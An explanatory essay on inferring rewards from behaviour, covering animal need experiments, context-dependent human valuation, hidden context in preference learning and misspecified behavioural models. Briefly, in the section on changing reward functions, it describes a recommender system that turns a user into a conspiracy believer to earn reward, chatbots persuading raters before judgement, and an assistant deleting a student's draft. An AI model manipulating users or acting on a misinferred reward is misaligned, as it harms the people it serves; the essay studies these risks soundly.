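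Robinson and Berridge then injected the rats with drugs that mimic the body's signals of sodium deficiency, a state these rats had never experienced. The next day they presented the levers without any solution. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it over 1,000% more than on any previous day, even though they had only ever found the salt solution disgusting. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change significantly.

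Even with a perfect record of the training days, an analyst would have inferred a negative reward for the salt and wrongly predicted that the rats would retreat.

The result also rules out models in which a need multiplies a learned value by a positive number, since a negative value would stay negative. Keramati and Gutkin's formula allows the sign to change, because the same salt moves a well-supplied body away from its set point and a depleted one towards it. Robinson and Berridge use a model that adds the logarithm of a factor representing the body's state to the learned value. If the learned value is −2 and the factor rises from 1 to 20, the total rises from −2 to −2 + ln 20 ≈ 1.

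However, a need does not affect all behaviour in the same way. Robinson and Berridge mention earlier experiments in which sodium-depleted rats had to taste salt again before they would perform actions that had earned it. They suggest that a cue makes a rat work out the salt's value afresh, whereas it chooses actions by remembering how good the salt was. So an observer who inferred a reward from the rats' approach to the lever could be wrong about what they would work for.

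### Thirsty mice in a labyrinth

Experimenters don't always control the need. In an experiment by Rosenberg and colleagues, ten thirsty mice explored a dark labyrinth of 127 junctions and endpoints for seven hours, with water available at one endpoint. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, modelled their reward as a sum of "goal maps" with changing weights:

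reward at time t = Σ (weight of map k at time t) × (value of the place on map k)

The weights can change only gradually. From 200 similar runs into the labyrinth, the method found one map with a high reward at the water port and another with a high reward at the entrance, which the mice used as home. The reward for water was higher at the start of a run, but after about six seconds the reward for home was higher.

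Ashwood and colleagues attribute this to satiation and fatigue, but six seconds is a short time for either. The port's timing could also explain it. The port gave water at most once every 90 seconds, so a mouse that had just drunk had a good reason to leave even if it was still thirsty. The model has no variable for whether the port is ready, so a change in the port's readiness would look like a change in the mouse's motivation.

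A second group of ten mice was not short of water, and the method found an "explore" map for them instead of a water map. This comparison doesn't isolate thirst either, because these mice had no water port in their labyrinth.

Other researchers have modelled the same thirsty mice as switching between separate reward functions. In *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023), the next reward function depends on the current one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also lets the switch depend on where the mouse is, and lets the reward depend on where the mouse has just been. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) models the switching with a small neural network that has a memory, so it can in principle take account of everything the mouse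 has done so far.

| Model | What the motive depends on | Motives found in thirsty mice |
|---|---|---|
| Ashwood and colleagues | Time since the run began | Water, home |
| *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning* | Previous motive | Thirsty, tired |
| Ke and colleagues | Previous motive and location | Water, home, explore |
| Sheng and colleagues | Everything so far | Water, home, explore |

The researchers chose the labels. Runs back to the entrance are attributed to tiredness in one model and to a "home" motive in the others, but nobody measured how tired the mice were.

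Ke and colleagues used 238 stretches of 500 steps each. In their model's explore mode, a mouse at the port gets a reward of 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying, while a mouse arriving from elsewhere gets 0.7. They explain this by the 90-second rule. The inferred reward therefore partly reflects how the equipment works. If an analyst reused this reward for a port that always gave water, leaving would still earn more than staying, although a thirsty mouse would presumably stay and drink.

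Remembering the last two locations is also a poor substitute for tracking time. It requires 127 × 127 = 16,129 states, and a port that will be ready in 5 seconds can still look the same as one that will be ready in 60. A countdown from 90 to 0 in whole seconds would need only 91 × 127 = 11,557 states.

A longer memory improved predictions. Sheng and colleagues report an average log-likelihood of −0.65 on behaviour not used for fitting, compared with −0.73 for the model by Ke and colleagues. If these are natural logarithms per move, the typical probability given to the mouse's actual choice rose from 48% to 52%.

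Sheng and colleagues also ran a simulation in which they knew the true rewards. An agent on a grid of 25 squares headed for a goal, and a hidden counter of its frustration rose by one each time it met a barrier. The probability of giving up and heading for the opposite corner was 0.15 times the counter, up to 0.9. Their model recovered both goals more accurately than the competing models did. A model without memory predicted the agent's moves almost as well but recovered the reward for giving up less accurately.

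### Acting before the need arises

The models by Ashwood, Ke, Sheng and their colleagues calculate the animal's plans as if its present motive would last forever. But animals often prepare for needs they don't yet have. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which a signal came before each injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop gradually disappeared, because the animals learned to warm themselves at the signal. When the signal came without alcohol on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal. An observer who knew only the animals' present temperature might conclude that they liked being too hot.

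Planning ahead can reverse the apparent reward. Suppose a mouse is at its set point of 10 for water but is about to make a trip that will use up 4 units. Drinking 2 units first has an immediate reward of −4. The trip then takes the mouse from 12 to 8, which is equally far from the set point, so the trip has a reward of 0. If the mouse doesn't drink, the trip takes it from 10 to 6 and has a reward of −16, or −14.4 after discounting at 0.9. Drinking is therefore the better choice, and an analyst who ignores the coming trip will infer that water has a positive reward for a mouse that isn't thirsty.

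### Counting the need as part of the state

The reward function need not change in any of these examples. If the state includes the rat's energy level, Keramati and Gutkin's formula stays the same all day while the state varies. Similarly, an animal that switches between three reward functions can be described as having a single reward function over pairs of location and motive. This is a good reply to the claim that needs make rewards unstable, and it implies that an analyst should store the rule that connects needs to rewards instead of the reward at one moment.

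Adding a need to the state, however, requires someone to observe or infer that need. It also increases the number of states. Dividing thirst into ten levels turns the 127 locations in the labyrinth into 1,270 states, and behaviour leaves one number undetermined for each state. If nobody measures the need, an analyst can attribute any change in behaviour to it, so no behaviour could refute the claim that the reward is constant.

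The larger problem is that behaviour seen only when an animal is sated reveals nothing about what it would do when hungry, unless the analyst assumes a formula. Even then the prediction may depend heavily on the formula. Suppose the rat's drive is half the *cubed* distance from its set point instead of the squared distance:

| Energy level | Reward for food, squared distance | Reward for food, half the cubed distance |
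|---|---|---|
| 10 | −4 | −4 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 20 | 76 |

Both formulas predict the same behaviour for a rat that always has food nearby and whose level is always 8 or 10 when it is offered the food. If the rat later becomes hungry and has to cross an unpleasant floor with a reward of −40 to reach the food, the first formula predicts that it will usually stay where it is and the second that it will almost always cross. Robinson and Berridge's rats are a more extreme case, because their sodium levels did not vary on the training days, so an analyst could not have fitted a formula to the effect of sodium.

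### Needs that no action can affect

A need can also be invisible when the animal experiences it every day. Suppose a keeper feeds a rat at random, so that it is hungry in half of all hours whatever it does. One analyst assigns a reward of −10 to each hungry hour and another assigns 0. No behaviour in this cage could show which is right, because the difference between the two rewards is potential shaping. With a discount factor of 0.9, a potential of 55 for being hungry and 45 for being full produces it:

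- hungry: 0.9 × 50 − 55 = −10
- full: 0.9 × 50 − 45 = 0

The average potential in the next hour is 50 after every action, so the shaping term is the same for every action. Any reward that depends only on an exogenous need is also the same for every action, as was the car household's dislike of rain.

Now suppose someone installs a lever that guarantees the rat will be full in the next hour, and the effort of pressing it has a reward of −3. If each hungry hour has a reward of −10, the value of pressing the lever is 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 − 3 = 1.5 higher than that of not pressing it, and at temperature 1 the rat presses it 82% of the time. If hunger has a reward of 0, the rat presses it only 5% of the time. The analysts' rewards fit the rat's behaviour in the old cage equally well but imply opposite conclusions about whether it would want the lever.

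The worms' plates held no food, so nothing a worm did during the hour could make it less hungry. A starved worm's tracks can show which temperatures it prefers, but not how bad it is for the worm to be starved. An analyst would need to know this to predict how much cold the worm would tolerate to reach food.

### Has the reward changed, or only the need?

We can learn little from behaviour about how needs alter the reward if the reward may be different at every time step. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, start from a result by Cao and colleagues that leaves one number per state undetermined at each step, or 63,500 numbers for 500 steps in the labyrinth. Shehab and colleagues choose the reward that changes as few times as possible while still explaining the behaviour exactly. Their algorithm works backwards from the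 last step, extends each period for as long as one constant reward can explain the behaviour, and provably finds the smallest number of changes.

This is reasonable for an agent that occasionally takes on a new task, but hunger usually changes gradually, so the method would have to split that change into many separate rewards. If the state included the energy level, a single, fixed reward might explain the same behaviour.

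An experimenter can distinguish the effect of taste from that of hunger by offering more than one food. Keramati and Gutkin model very tasty food by adding a bonus to its reward that doesn't depend on need. With a bonus of 6, tasty food has a reward of −4 + 6 = 2 for a rat at its set point, the same as plain food for a rat 1.5 units short of it. An experimenter who offers only one food can't tell whether the food is tasty or the rat is mildly hungry. But if tasty and plain food have the same nutrients, their rewards differ by 6 at every level of hunger, so a change in that difference indicates a change in taste.

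Portion sizes can also help. At level 8, portions of 2, 4 and 6 units have rewards of 4, 0 and −12, so the rat prefers the smallest. At level 4, the same portions have rewards of 20, 32 and 36, so it prefers the largest. If the rat instead came to care twice as much about food, all the rewards would double but its favourite portion would stay the same. Keramati and Gutkin propose testing their theory by checking whether reward rises and then falls as portions grow, since in models that multiply need by portion size, a hungry animal always prefers more.

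However, an observer cannot tell from a rat's food choices whether its level or its set point has changed. A rat at level 4 with a set point of 10 behaves exactly like one at level 6 with a set point of 12, because the formula depends only on the gap between the two. To find out which has changed, the observer has to measure the body.

Another check is to return the need to its earlier level. When Robinson and Berridge retested their rats after five days of free access to salt, the rats' attraction to the salt lever had partly turned back into avoidance. This is strong evidence that the need caused most of the change. The reversal may have been incomplete because the rats had by then tasted the salt when it was pleasant, and may also have learned from that experience.

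Brain recordings provide evidence that doesn't depend on a model of how animals choose. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, dopamine neurons in rats fired below their normal rate when the animals tasted salt in their ordinary state. After the rats were depleted of sodium, the same taste produced larger peaks than those previously recorded for sugar.

Inferred rewards have so far matched dopamine only loosely. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.3 between average inferred reward and average dopamine in mice wandering around an empty arena. Ke and colleagues, using the same recordings, found correlations from 0.04 to 0.48 for five different motives. These figures are hard to interpret because many neuroscientists think dopamine signals the difference between received and expected reward, not the reward itself. Potential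 shaping would also change the correlation without changing how well the reward fits the behaviour.

For the mice in the labyrinth, a simpler test would be to turn off the water. In the model by Ke and colleagues, the mouse's location affects which motive comes next, so a mouse at the water port may switch to another goal whether or not it has drunk. If thirst drives the search instead, the mouse should keep looking for water until it drinks. The first few visits to the port would be the most informative, because after that the mice would start to learn that it was dry.

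## Do people value the same option differently across settings and over time?

An experimenter can measure how long an animal has gone without food. People's valuations also depend on things that are harder to observe, such as which other options were available when they first learned about an option, or what a machine has recommended to them since.

### Preferring 7.5 cents to 25

In *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning* (Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues, 2018), 60 people chose between abstract symbols for money. During learning, the symbols always came in the same four pairs. In one pair, each symbol paid either 1 euro or nothing, and in another, either 10 cents or nothing. In the other two pairs, people could lose 10 cents or 1 euro. The better symbol in each pair gave the better outcome 75% of the time, and the worse symbol gave it 25% of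 the time. In a transfer test afterwards, people chose between symbols in every possible pairing, without seeing the results.

In that test, people chose the better 10-cent symbol 71% of the time and the worse 1-euro symbol 41% of the time, averaged over all the symbols each was paired with, but the first was worth 7.5 cents per choice and the second 25 cents. They also preferred the 10-cent symbol when the two were paired directly. They chose the better of the symbols that lost 10 cents more often than the worse of the symbols that won 10 cents (56% against 42%), although the first lost 2.5 cents on average and the second gained 2.5 cents.

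Range adaptation would explain this. Under this rule, people judge an outcome by where it lies between the worst and best outcomes in its setting:

adapted reward = (outcome − lowest outcome) / (highest outcome − lowest outcome)

The adapted reward for winning is 1 in both the 10-cent pair and the 1-euro pair. In the pairs with losses, it is 0 for losing and 1 for escaping the loss. With complete adaptation, the better symbol in every pair would be worth 0.75 and the worse one 0.25. Bavard and colleagues used a slightly different formula that gives the same values in this task. A mix of the adapted reward and the actual amount of money fitted the choices best, with an average weight of about one half on the adapted reward.

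| Symbol | Average payoff in euros | Fully adapted value | Half-and-half value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins €1, better | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Wins €1, worse | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Wins 10 cents, better | 0.075 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Wins 10 cents, worse | 0.025 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Loses 10 cents, better | −0.025 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| Loses 10 cents, worse | −0.075 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Loses €1, better | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
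| Loses €1, worse | −0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

The last column reproduces both reversals. It also makes a symbol that loses 25 cents on average exactly as attractive as one that wins 25 cents.

An analyst who assumed that the transfer choices reflect people's preferences would infer that they prefer the better 10-cent symbol to the worse 1-euro symbol. A machine that chose for them on this basis would cost them 17.5 cents per choice. The choice seems more like a mistake, because people were told to pick the symbol with the highest value. But the analyst couldn't detect this mistake from the original pairs, because in each pair the symbol with the higher adapted value also has the higher actual value.

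Adaptation also has benefits. People who put more weight on adapted rewards were better at learning the 10-cent pairs, where the actual difference between the symbols was small, but did worse in the transfer test. Differences in this weight accounted for 42% of the variation in transfer performance. The weight was higher in an experiment that often showed people what the other symbol would have paid (0.58, compared with 0.34), so having more information about each pair was associated with worse choices between symbols from different pairs. In *Two sides of the same coin*, Bavard, Rustichini and Palminteri (2021) studied these benefits and costs in eight more experiments with 800 people.

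### Habit, goals or adapted values?

The better symbol in a pair is also the one people have chosen most often, so they may pick it again out of habit. Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel (2025) tested this explanation in *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making*, using nine new tasks with 351 people and six earlier datasets with 350, including the 2018 data.

Several of their tasks had two symbols that each paid 10 cents with a probability of 70%. One was paired with a symbol that paid 50% of the time and the other with one that paid 20% of the time. Both pairs had the same possible outcomes, 0 and 10 cents, so range adaptation would not make people prefer either 70% symbol. Yet in experiments of this kind people often prefer the one that was paired with the 20% symbol. Repetition can explain this, because people learn more easily that this symbol is the better one in its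 pair and so choose it more often during learning. Wagner and colleagues report that a model with only reward learning and repetition fitted better than every alternative they tried, including several kinds of adaptation. People also gave repeated options higher subjective valuations, so repetition may change how much they think an option is worth as well as which option they choose.

Another possibility is that people reward themselves for reaching a goal, such as picking the better symbol of the pair, on top of the money they win. *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* reports an experiment in which 75 people chose between the better options from losing settings and the worse options from winning settings. They chose the option with the higher expected payoff only 40% of the time. Models based on goals and models based on range adaptation both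 described their behaviour adequately.

A larger re-analysis, Hoxha and Palminteri's *Introducing the CORTEX database* (2025), compared three models using data from 2,534 participants in 31 experiments, and the best model depended on the measure of fit. On one standard measure, range adaptation was best for 1,254 people and learning of actual amounts for 1,094. On another, which penalises extra parameters more heavily, learning of actual amounts was best for 1,481 people and range adaptation for 916. The third model, which compares each outcome with the average in its setting, came last on both measures. Hoxha and Palminteri favour range adaptation, but that conclusion depends on the first measure, and they did not include the repetition or goal models.

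Tohidi-Moghaddam and Tsetsos (2025), in *The timescale and direction of influence of a third inferior alternative*, asked 98 people to state the values of three options before choosing between them. The stated values already depended on context, which is hard to explain by repetition of choices alone. The effect also does not seem to require sophisticated reasoning about money. Bordeaux Neurocampus, a research centre, describes an experiment in which rats and humans both preferred the better option of a poor pair to the worse option of a good pair, even though the latter was rewarded more often.

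Which explanation is right matters when reusing an inferred reward. If people repeat a choice out of habit, a machine that serves them should ignore the habit, but a forecast of their behaviour has to include it. Under either explanation, to fully explain a choice, an analyst needs to know which options people learned about together as well as which are on offer today.

### Averaging over circumstances that nobody recorded

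Developers train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and a program infers a reward from their judgements. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the judgements but is missing from the program's input, such as the judge's identity, the instructions the judge followed or the day of the week. Large preference datasets usually lack such information.

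In one example, a chatbot advises school students on applying to college. Suppose 80% of its users have well-off parents and lose 1 unit of utility from reading about the Pell Grant, which helps students from poor families, while the other 20% gain 20 units. The average effect is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2, so the chatbot should mention the grant. But 80% of comparisons go against mentioning it, so the usual softmax model of comparisons gives mentioning it a reward of log(0.2/0.8), or about −1.4, relative to leaving it out. At a school where 80% of students are poor, 80% will want the information, but that reward still predicts that only 20% will.

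More comparisons from the same users would not help. Unlike one person's error rate, the 80% reflects only how many people prefer an answer, not how strongly they prefer it. If the poorer students gained only 2 from the information, every comparison would come out the same way, but the average effect would be −0.4 and the chatbot should leave the information out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank options by average utility using such comparisons alone.

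With unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, the standard method ranks options by their Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons an option wins. Borda count is an 18th-century voting rule under which the order of two options can depend on a third.

Suppose 60% of users rank three answers A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. If the developers compare only A and B, A wins 60% of the time and gets the higher reward. If they add C, A wins 60% of the time against both B and C. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%, so B now gets a higher reward than A. The softmax model fitted to all three pairs predicts that 58% of users prefer B to A, but only 40% do.

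The inferred reward therefore depends on which options the developers happened to compare. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) extends the result to options drawn with unequal probabilities, where an option's score is its chance of beating another option drawn at random. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) describes the fitted reward as the one whose softmax model comes closest to the actual preferences, even when no softmax model fits them exactly.

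Hidden context does less harm when it affects all options in the same way. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the method ranks options correctly, under mild conditions, if deviations from average utility are independent and have the same distribution for every option. The grant doesn't meet that condition, because it matters a great deal to a few people and hardly at all to the rest.

To address this, they estimate a range of possible utilities for each answer instead of a single number. They tested the method on a dataset in which some judges had compared answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, without telling the program which criterion each judge had used. In one version of the method, the recorded features explained 89% of the variation in utility for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined, which indicated that the features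 left out something that affected the judges' choices.

They also tested the rewards on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. A cautious score, based on the low end of each answer's estimated range, reduced this to 13% in the better version, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. Caution is reasonable when people disagree about harm. In the Pell Grant example, it could help or hurt, depending on whether the low end reflects the students who find the information tedious or those who would miss it. The method shows that people disagree about an answer, but not who disagrees or why.

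### Teaching a robot when the stove matters

An analyst who knows that circumstances matter may do better to ask about them directly than to average over them. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) do this for kitchen robots in *Context Matters*. They give the example of a person who wants the robot to keep away from a hot stove but does not care how close it comes to a cold one. They argue that the person's preference for safety is the same in both cases, and that the heat changes only how much distance from the stove matters.

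Their method gives each feature of the scene, such as distance from the stove, a *calibrated* version that accounts for the circumstances. Suppose a robot passes close to the stove and scores 0.2 out of 1 for distance. The calibrated score stays at 0.2 if the stove is hot and becomes 1 if it is cold. Someone who gives this feature a weight of 2 loses 1.6 points of reward when the robot passes a hot stove, so they would accept a detour that reduces reward by 1 point. Someone with a weight of 1 loses only 0.8 points and would rather have the robot go straight past. Neither wants a detour around a cold stove. The same calibrated feature works for both people, so the robot has to learn only the weight for each new user.

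Choices between whole situations show only the combined effect of the weight and the calibrated score, much as choices between bets show only probability multiplied by utility. The researchers separate the weight from the score by showing people two situations and asking in which one the robot better respects a particular feature. People can also answer that the situations are equal on that feature, as they should if the stove is off in both.

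In simulations of a robot arm carrying a block, a cup or a utensil, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested the learned features on ten new sets of weights per task. To reach the same accuracy, their method needed a tenth as many questions about overall preferences as methods that learn a shared representation from many users' preferences. With 5 to 10 such questions, it was up to 15% more accurate. Participants in a 12-person study were able to teach the robot their own preferences about context.

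The simulated users, however, had rewards built from calibrated features, which is the structure the method assumes. The tests also covered new trade-offs between familiar features, which is a narrower kind of transfer than moving to a new kitchen with hazards the robot has never asked about. If a frightening accident made a person value safety more, their weight on safety would change, and the robot would have to relearn it.

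### Which Bob should the machine serve?

A machine that learns a person's reward function may also change it. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this as a decision problem in which the person's reward function can change from step to step, partly because of what the machine does.

In one of their examples, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially dislikes this material and gives it a reward of −100. After seeing it once, he becomes a believer and gives it 100, but he returns to his earlier view if the system stops showing it. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0. The table compares the two options over three steps, depending on which of Bob's views is used to score them.

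| Reward that counts | Show theories three times | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's reward at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 |
| Bob's first reward | −300 | 0 |
| Bob's last reward | 300 | 0 |

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks come closest to the first row, and that standard training from human feedback resembles the last row, because people judge a chatbot's answer after it may already have persuaded them. Planning only two steps ahead would remove the incentive in the first row, because the total over two steps is 0. But it would not help with clickbait, which is rewarded immediately and reduces the user's trust only later.

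An analyst who infers a reward once and stores it is using the person's first reward. This seems safest here, but if Bob is already a believer when the analyst infers his reward, the system will keep him a believer and win him back if he changes his mind. Using the first reward can also lead a machine to change the person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A machine that optimises for his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though his new reward for that life is −10 per step.

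Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including these three, and find problems with all of them. Their most cautious proposal allows the machine to act only if the result scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. This prevents harm to any version of Bob, but in his case no action meets the condition, so the machine must do nothing.

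The difficulty remains even if the observer knows both of Bob's reward functions and exactly how he moves between them. Adding the hungry rat's energy level to the state was enough to restore a single reward function, but adding Bob's beliefs doesn't determine whether showing him the first conspiracy theory should count as −100 or 100. Observing him in more environments could make both numbers more precise, but the observer couldn't learn from any of his choices which one the machine ought to use.

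Suppose the machine gives piano lessons instead. Bob hates them as a beginner, loves them once he can play, and loses interest if he stops. The numbers and transitions are the same, yet many people would now want the machine to continue. Carroll and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to identify the right objective from the formal structure of the problem, because the right objective depends on which kinds of influence are legitimate.

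*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) raises a similar question about people whose moral judgements shift between sessions. A developer could use the latest judgements, the earlier ones or some combination. The paper suggests giving weight to a change that reflects better-formed preferences, and perhaps ignoring one that happens because people no longer consider all the information. To apply that rule, the developer has to know why people changed their answers, which can't be determined from the answers alone.

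### Do stable preferences exist underneath?

Standard economic models treat preferences as stable, complete and defined on an absolute scale, according to the French research agency ANR. *Context Matters* makes a similar assumption about the weights people give to safety and speed. On this view, behaviour varies because of circumstances that an analyst could in principle record and correct for.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) takes the opposite view, that people form preferences partly through the interaction that elicits them. A system that asks questions and acts on the answers therefore helps produce the preferences it is meant to measure. If so, asking more questions may not bring the analyst closer to a reward that existed beforehand.

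The symbol experiments support a position in between. People's choices in the transfer test partly followed the actual payoffs, which would not have happened if they had made up their preferences on the spot, but the choices also carried over traces of the original pairs. The payoffs provide a standard for correcting these choices. If an experimenter told participants that one symbol pays 7.5 cents on average and the other 25, most would presumably switch. If people's informed answers converge whatever they saw first, it makes sense to speak of a stable preference and to infer a reward from those answers. Bob, however, might know everything relevant about his recommendations and still answer differently depending on which version of him the analyst asks.

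## What happens if the agent does not choose as the model assumes?

Every method described so far relies on a behavioural model, an assumed rule for how a reward produces a policy. Real people don't follow any of the standard rules exactly, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points to detectable differences between human data and data generated from those rules. If an observer is wrong about how someone chooses, the error enters the inferred reward and carries over to new situations where that reward is used.

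*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work. An observer who assumes the student overvalues short-term pleasures might conclude instead that the student enjoys long nights of writing. An assistant acting on that inferred reward might delete the draft so the student could write it again.

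### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

An observer who doesn't want to assume a behavioural model could try to infer both the model and the reward from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot determine both. They call the rule that turns a reward function into a policy a *planner*. The planner includes all of a person's biases, so together with a reward function it accounts for everything the person does.

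For any policy and any reward function, some planner maps that reward to that policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and always return the policy. Watching the agent in more environments doesn't necessarily help identify the reward.

Such a planner looks contrived, and scientists usually deal with contrived explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore measure the complexity of a planner and a reward by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both. They then give three useless pairs that fit any policy:

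- a planner that ignores the reward, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else

These useless pairs are about as simple as an explanation can be. Each needs only a few more lines than the shortest program that describes the person's policy. A program that describes the correct planner and reward can't be much shorter than that one, because running the planner on the reward produces the same policy.

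This remains true if the shortest description of someone's behaviour is "plans ahead with these rewards". The program for a planner that ignores the reward it is given can contain that whole description. A preference for simplicity may therefore help an observer predict behaviour, but it doesn't show which part of the explanation is the reward.

It also does not rule out a reversed explanation. Suppose the car household maximises its rewards of 0 for keeping a sound car, −4 for replacing it, −2 for keeping a worn one and −4 for replacing that. A household with rewards of 0, 4, 2 and 4 that always chose the plan that minimised its rewards would behave in exactly the same way. The program for this explanation is only two minus signs longer.

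Both explanations predict the same behaviour at home, on the coast and everywhere else. An economist could forecast with either, as long as each reward stays paired with its own planner. But a machine that maximised the reversed reward on the household's behalf would replace the car every year, which is the worst possible plan by the true reward.

### Can psychology supply what simplicity cannot?

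The argument about reversed pairs requires only a programming language in which a minus sign adds little to a program's length. The claim that the correct pair is more complex than the useless ones is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support by pointing out how much detail an accurate planner would need. For example, in one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The planner would have to specify the size of this effect and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

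People nevertheless judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Anyone who knows that people tend to underestimate how long tasks take can infer that the student wanted to finish on time. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. They call these *normative assumptions* because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour.

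Psychological findings depend on such assumptions too. To call a missed deadline a mistake, a psychologist must assume that the student wanted to meet it. Asking the student doesn't remove the assumption, because answering is also behaviour, and a planner that reverses all the student's other choices could reverse the answers too.

For the student, the assumption is so weak that hardly anyone would object to it, but other cases are harder. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An observer who used people's own judgements to identify their mistakes would infer different rewards for those people before and after the argument.

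How someone reaches a decision might provide evidence that their behaviour can't. In another of their examples, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. The two rewards are opposites. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could check whether it used the cards or Bob's manner, but would still have to know what its variables stood for.

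Reward inference is still possible despite the theorem, but it requires some assumption about the planner or the reward that does not come from the behaviour. Even the modest assumption that people are usually fairly good at getting what they want rules out the reversed household.

### Which wrong models still give a usable reward?

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate work out how wrong a behavioural model can be before the inferred reward has the wrong optimal policies. The Boltzmann-rational model, a softmax model in which the agent ignores its own future mistakes, tolerates the most error of the standard models. An analyst who assumes it will infer a reward with the right optimal policies if, in every state, the real agent sometimes takes each action and takes the best action more often than any other. The result does not otherwise depend on how often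 the agent makes mistakes or why.

If the analyst also wants the reward to rank all other policies correctly, the model can be wrong only about the temperature, an error that just rescales the reward. If the analyst instead assumes that the agent is a perfect maximiser, that assumption must be exactly right.

Villin and colleagues give a related guarantee for their method of choosing environments. If an expert acts on a slightly wrong reward, the learned reward transfers about as well as the expert's own behaviour. But the guarantee requires the expert to act on the *same* wrong reward in every environment, so it doesn't cover many human biases.

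Skalse and Abate's guarantee covers only the source environment, and an error that is harmless there can do damage elsewhere, as the car household shows. The household allows for its own future mistakes, but suppose an analyst treats it as Boltzmann-rational and knows the true rewards for keeping a car. As calculated earlier, the analyst then infers a reward of −5.1 for replacing a worn car instead of −4.

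At home, this makes no difference to the best plan, which is to replace every worn car. On the coast, where cars wear out three times as fast, that plan is still best under the true reward, but under the inferred reward it is better never to replace a worn car. For a household with a worn car, a machine that never replaced it would reduce total value by 3.4.

### A small error in the discount factor

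In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study how much a small error in the model of behaviour can distort the inferred reward. They prove that if an analyst assumes a slightly wrong discount factor, the inferred reward can differ from the true one about as much as two unrelated rewards do. The result holds for every model in which shaping leaves behaviour unchanged, and for almost every environment.

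Suppose a training course has a reward of −90 this year and 101 next year. With a discount factor of 0.9, taking the course is worth −90 + 90.9 = 0.9, so at temperature 1 a person takes it 71% of the time. An analyst who knows this year's reward but assumes a discount factor of 0.91 solves −90 + 0.91b = 0.9 and infers that next year's reward is b = 99.9 instead of 101.

The inferred benefit is only about 1% too low, but an adviser who combines it with the correct discount factor will value the course at −90 + 0.9 × 99.9 = −0.1 and recommend against it. If the course had a reward of −900 this year and 1,001 next year, it would still be worth 0.9, but an error of 0.001 in the discount factor would be enough to reverse the advice. Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of people's discount rates cover a fairly wide range.

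Errors this large occur only when large rewards nearly cancel. The car household has no such rewards, so the rewards inferred from its choices are much less sensitive to the assumed discount factor. If an analyst correctly sets the reward for replacement to −4 but assumes a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.9, the inferred rewards for keeping a car are 0.03 and −1.85, close to the true 0 and −2. Planning with these inferred rewards and the correct discount factor gives the right plan both at home and on the coast. But education, pensions and medical treatment often do involve a large sacrifice now and a large benefit later.

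Skalse and Abate prove the same result for the case where the assumed transition law is slightly wrong. As with the unreliable door earlier, the worst cases involve strange rewards that average out under one set of probabilities but not under another.

Small errors in the observed policy can also reverse the inferred reward. An agent with very weak preferences chooses almost at random, and would choose almost the same way if those preferences were reversed. Ruling out very small rewards doesn't solve this, because a large reward can consist almost entirely of shaping, which has no effect on behaviour.

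### People who buy gym memberships and stay at home

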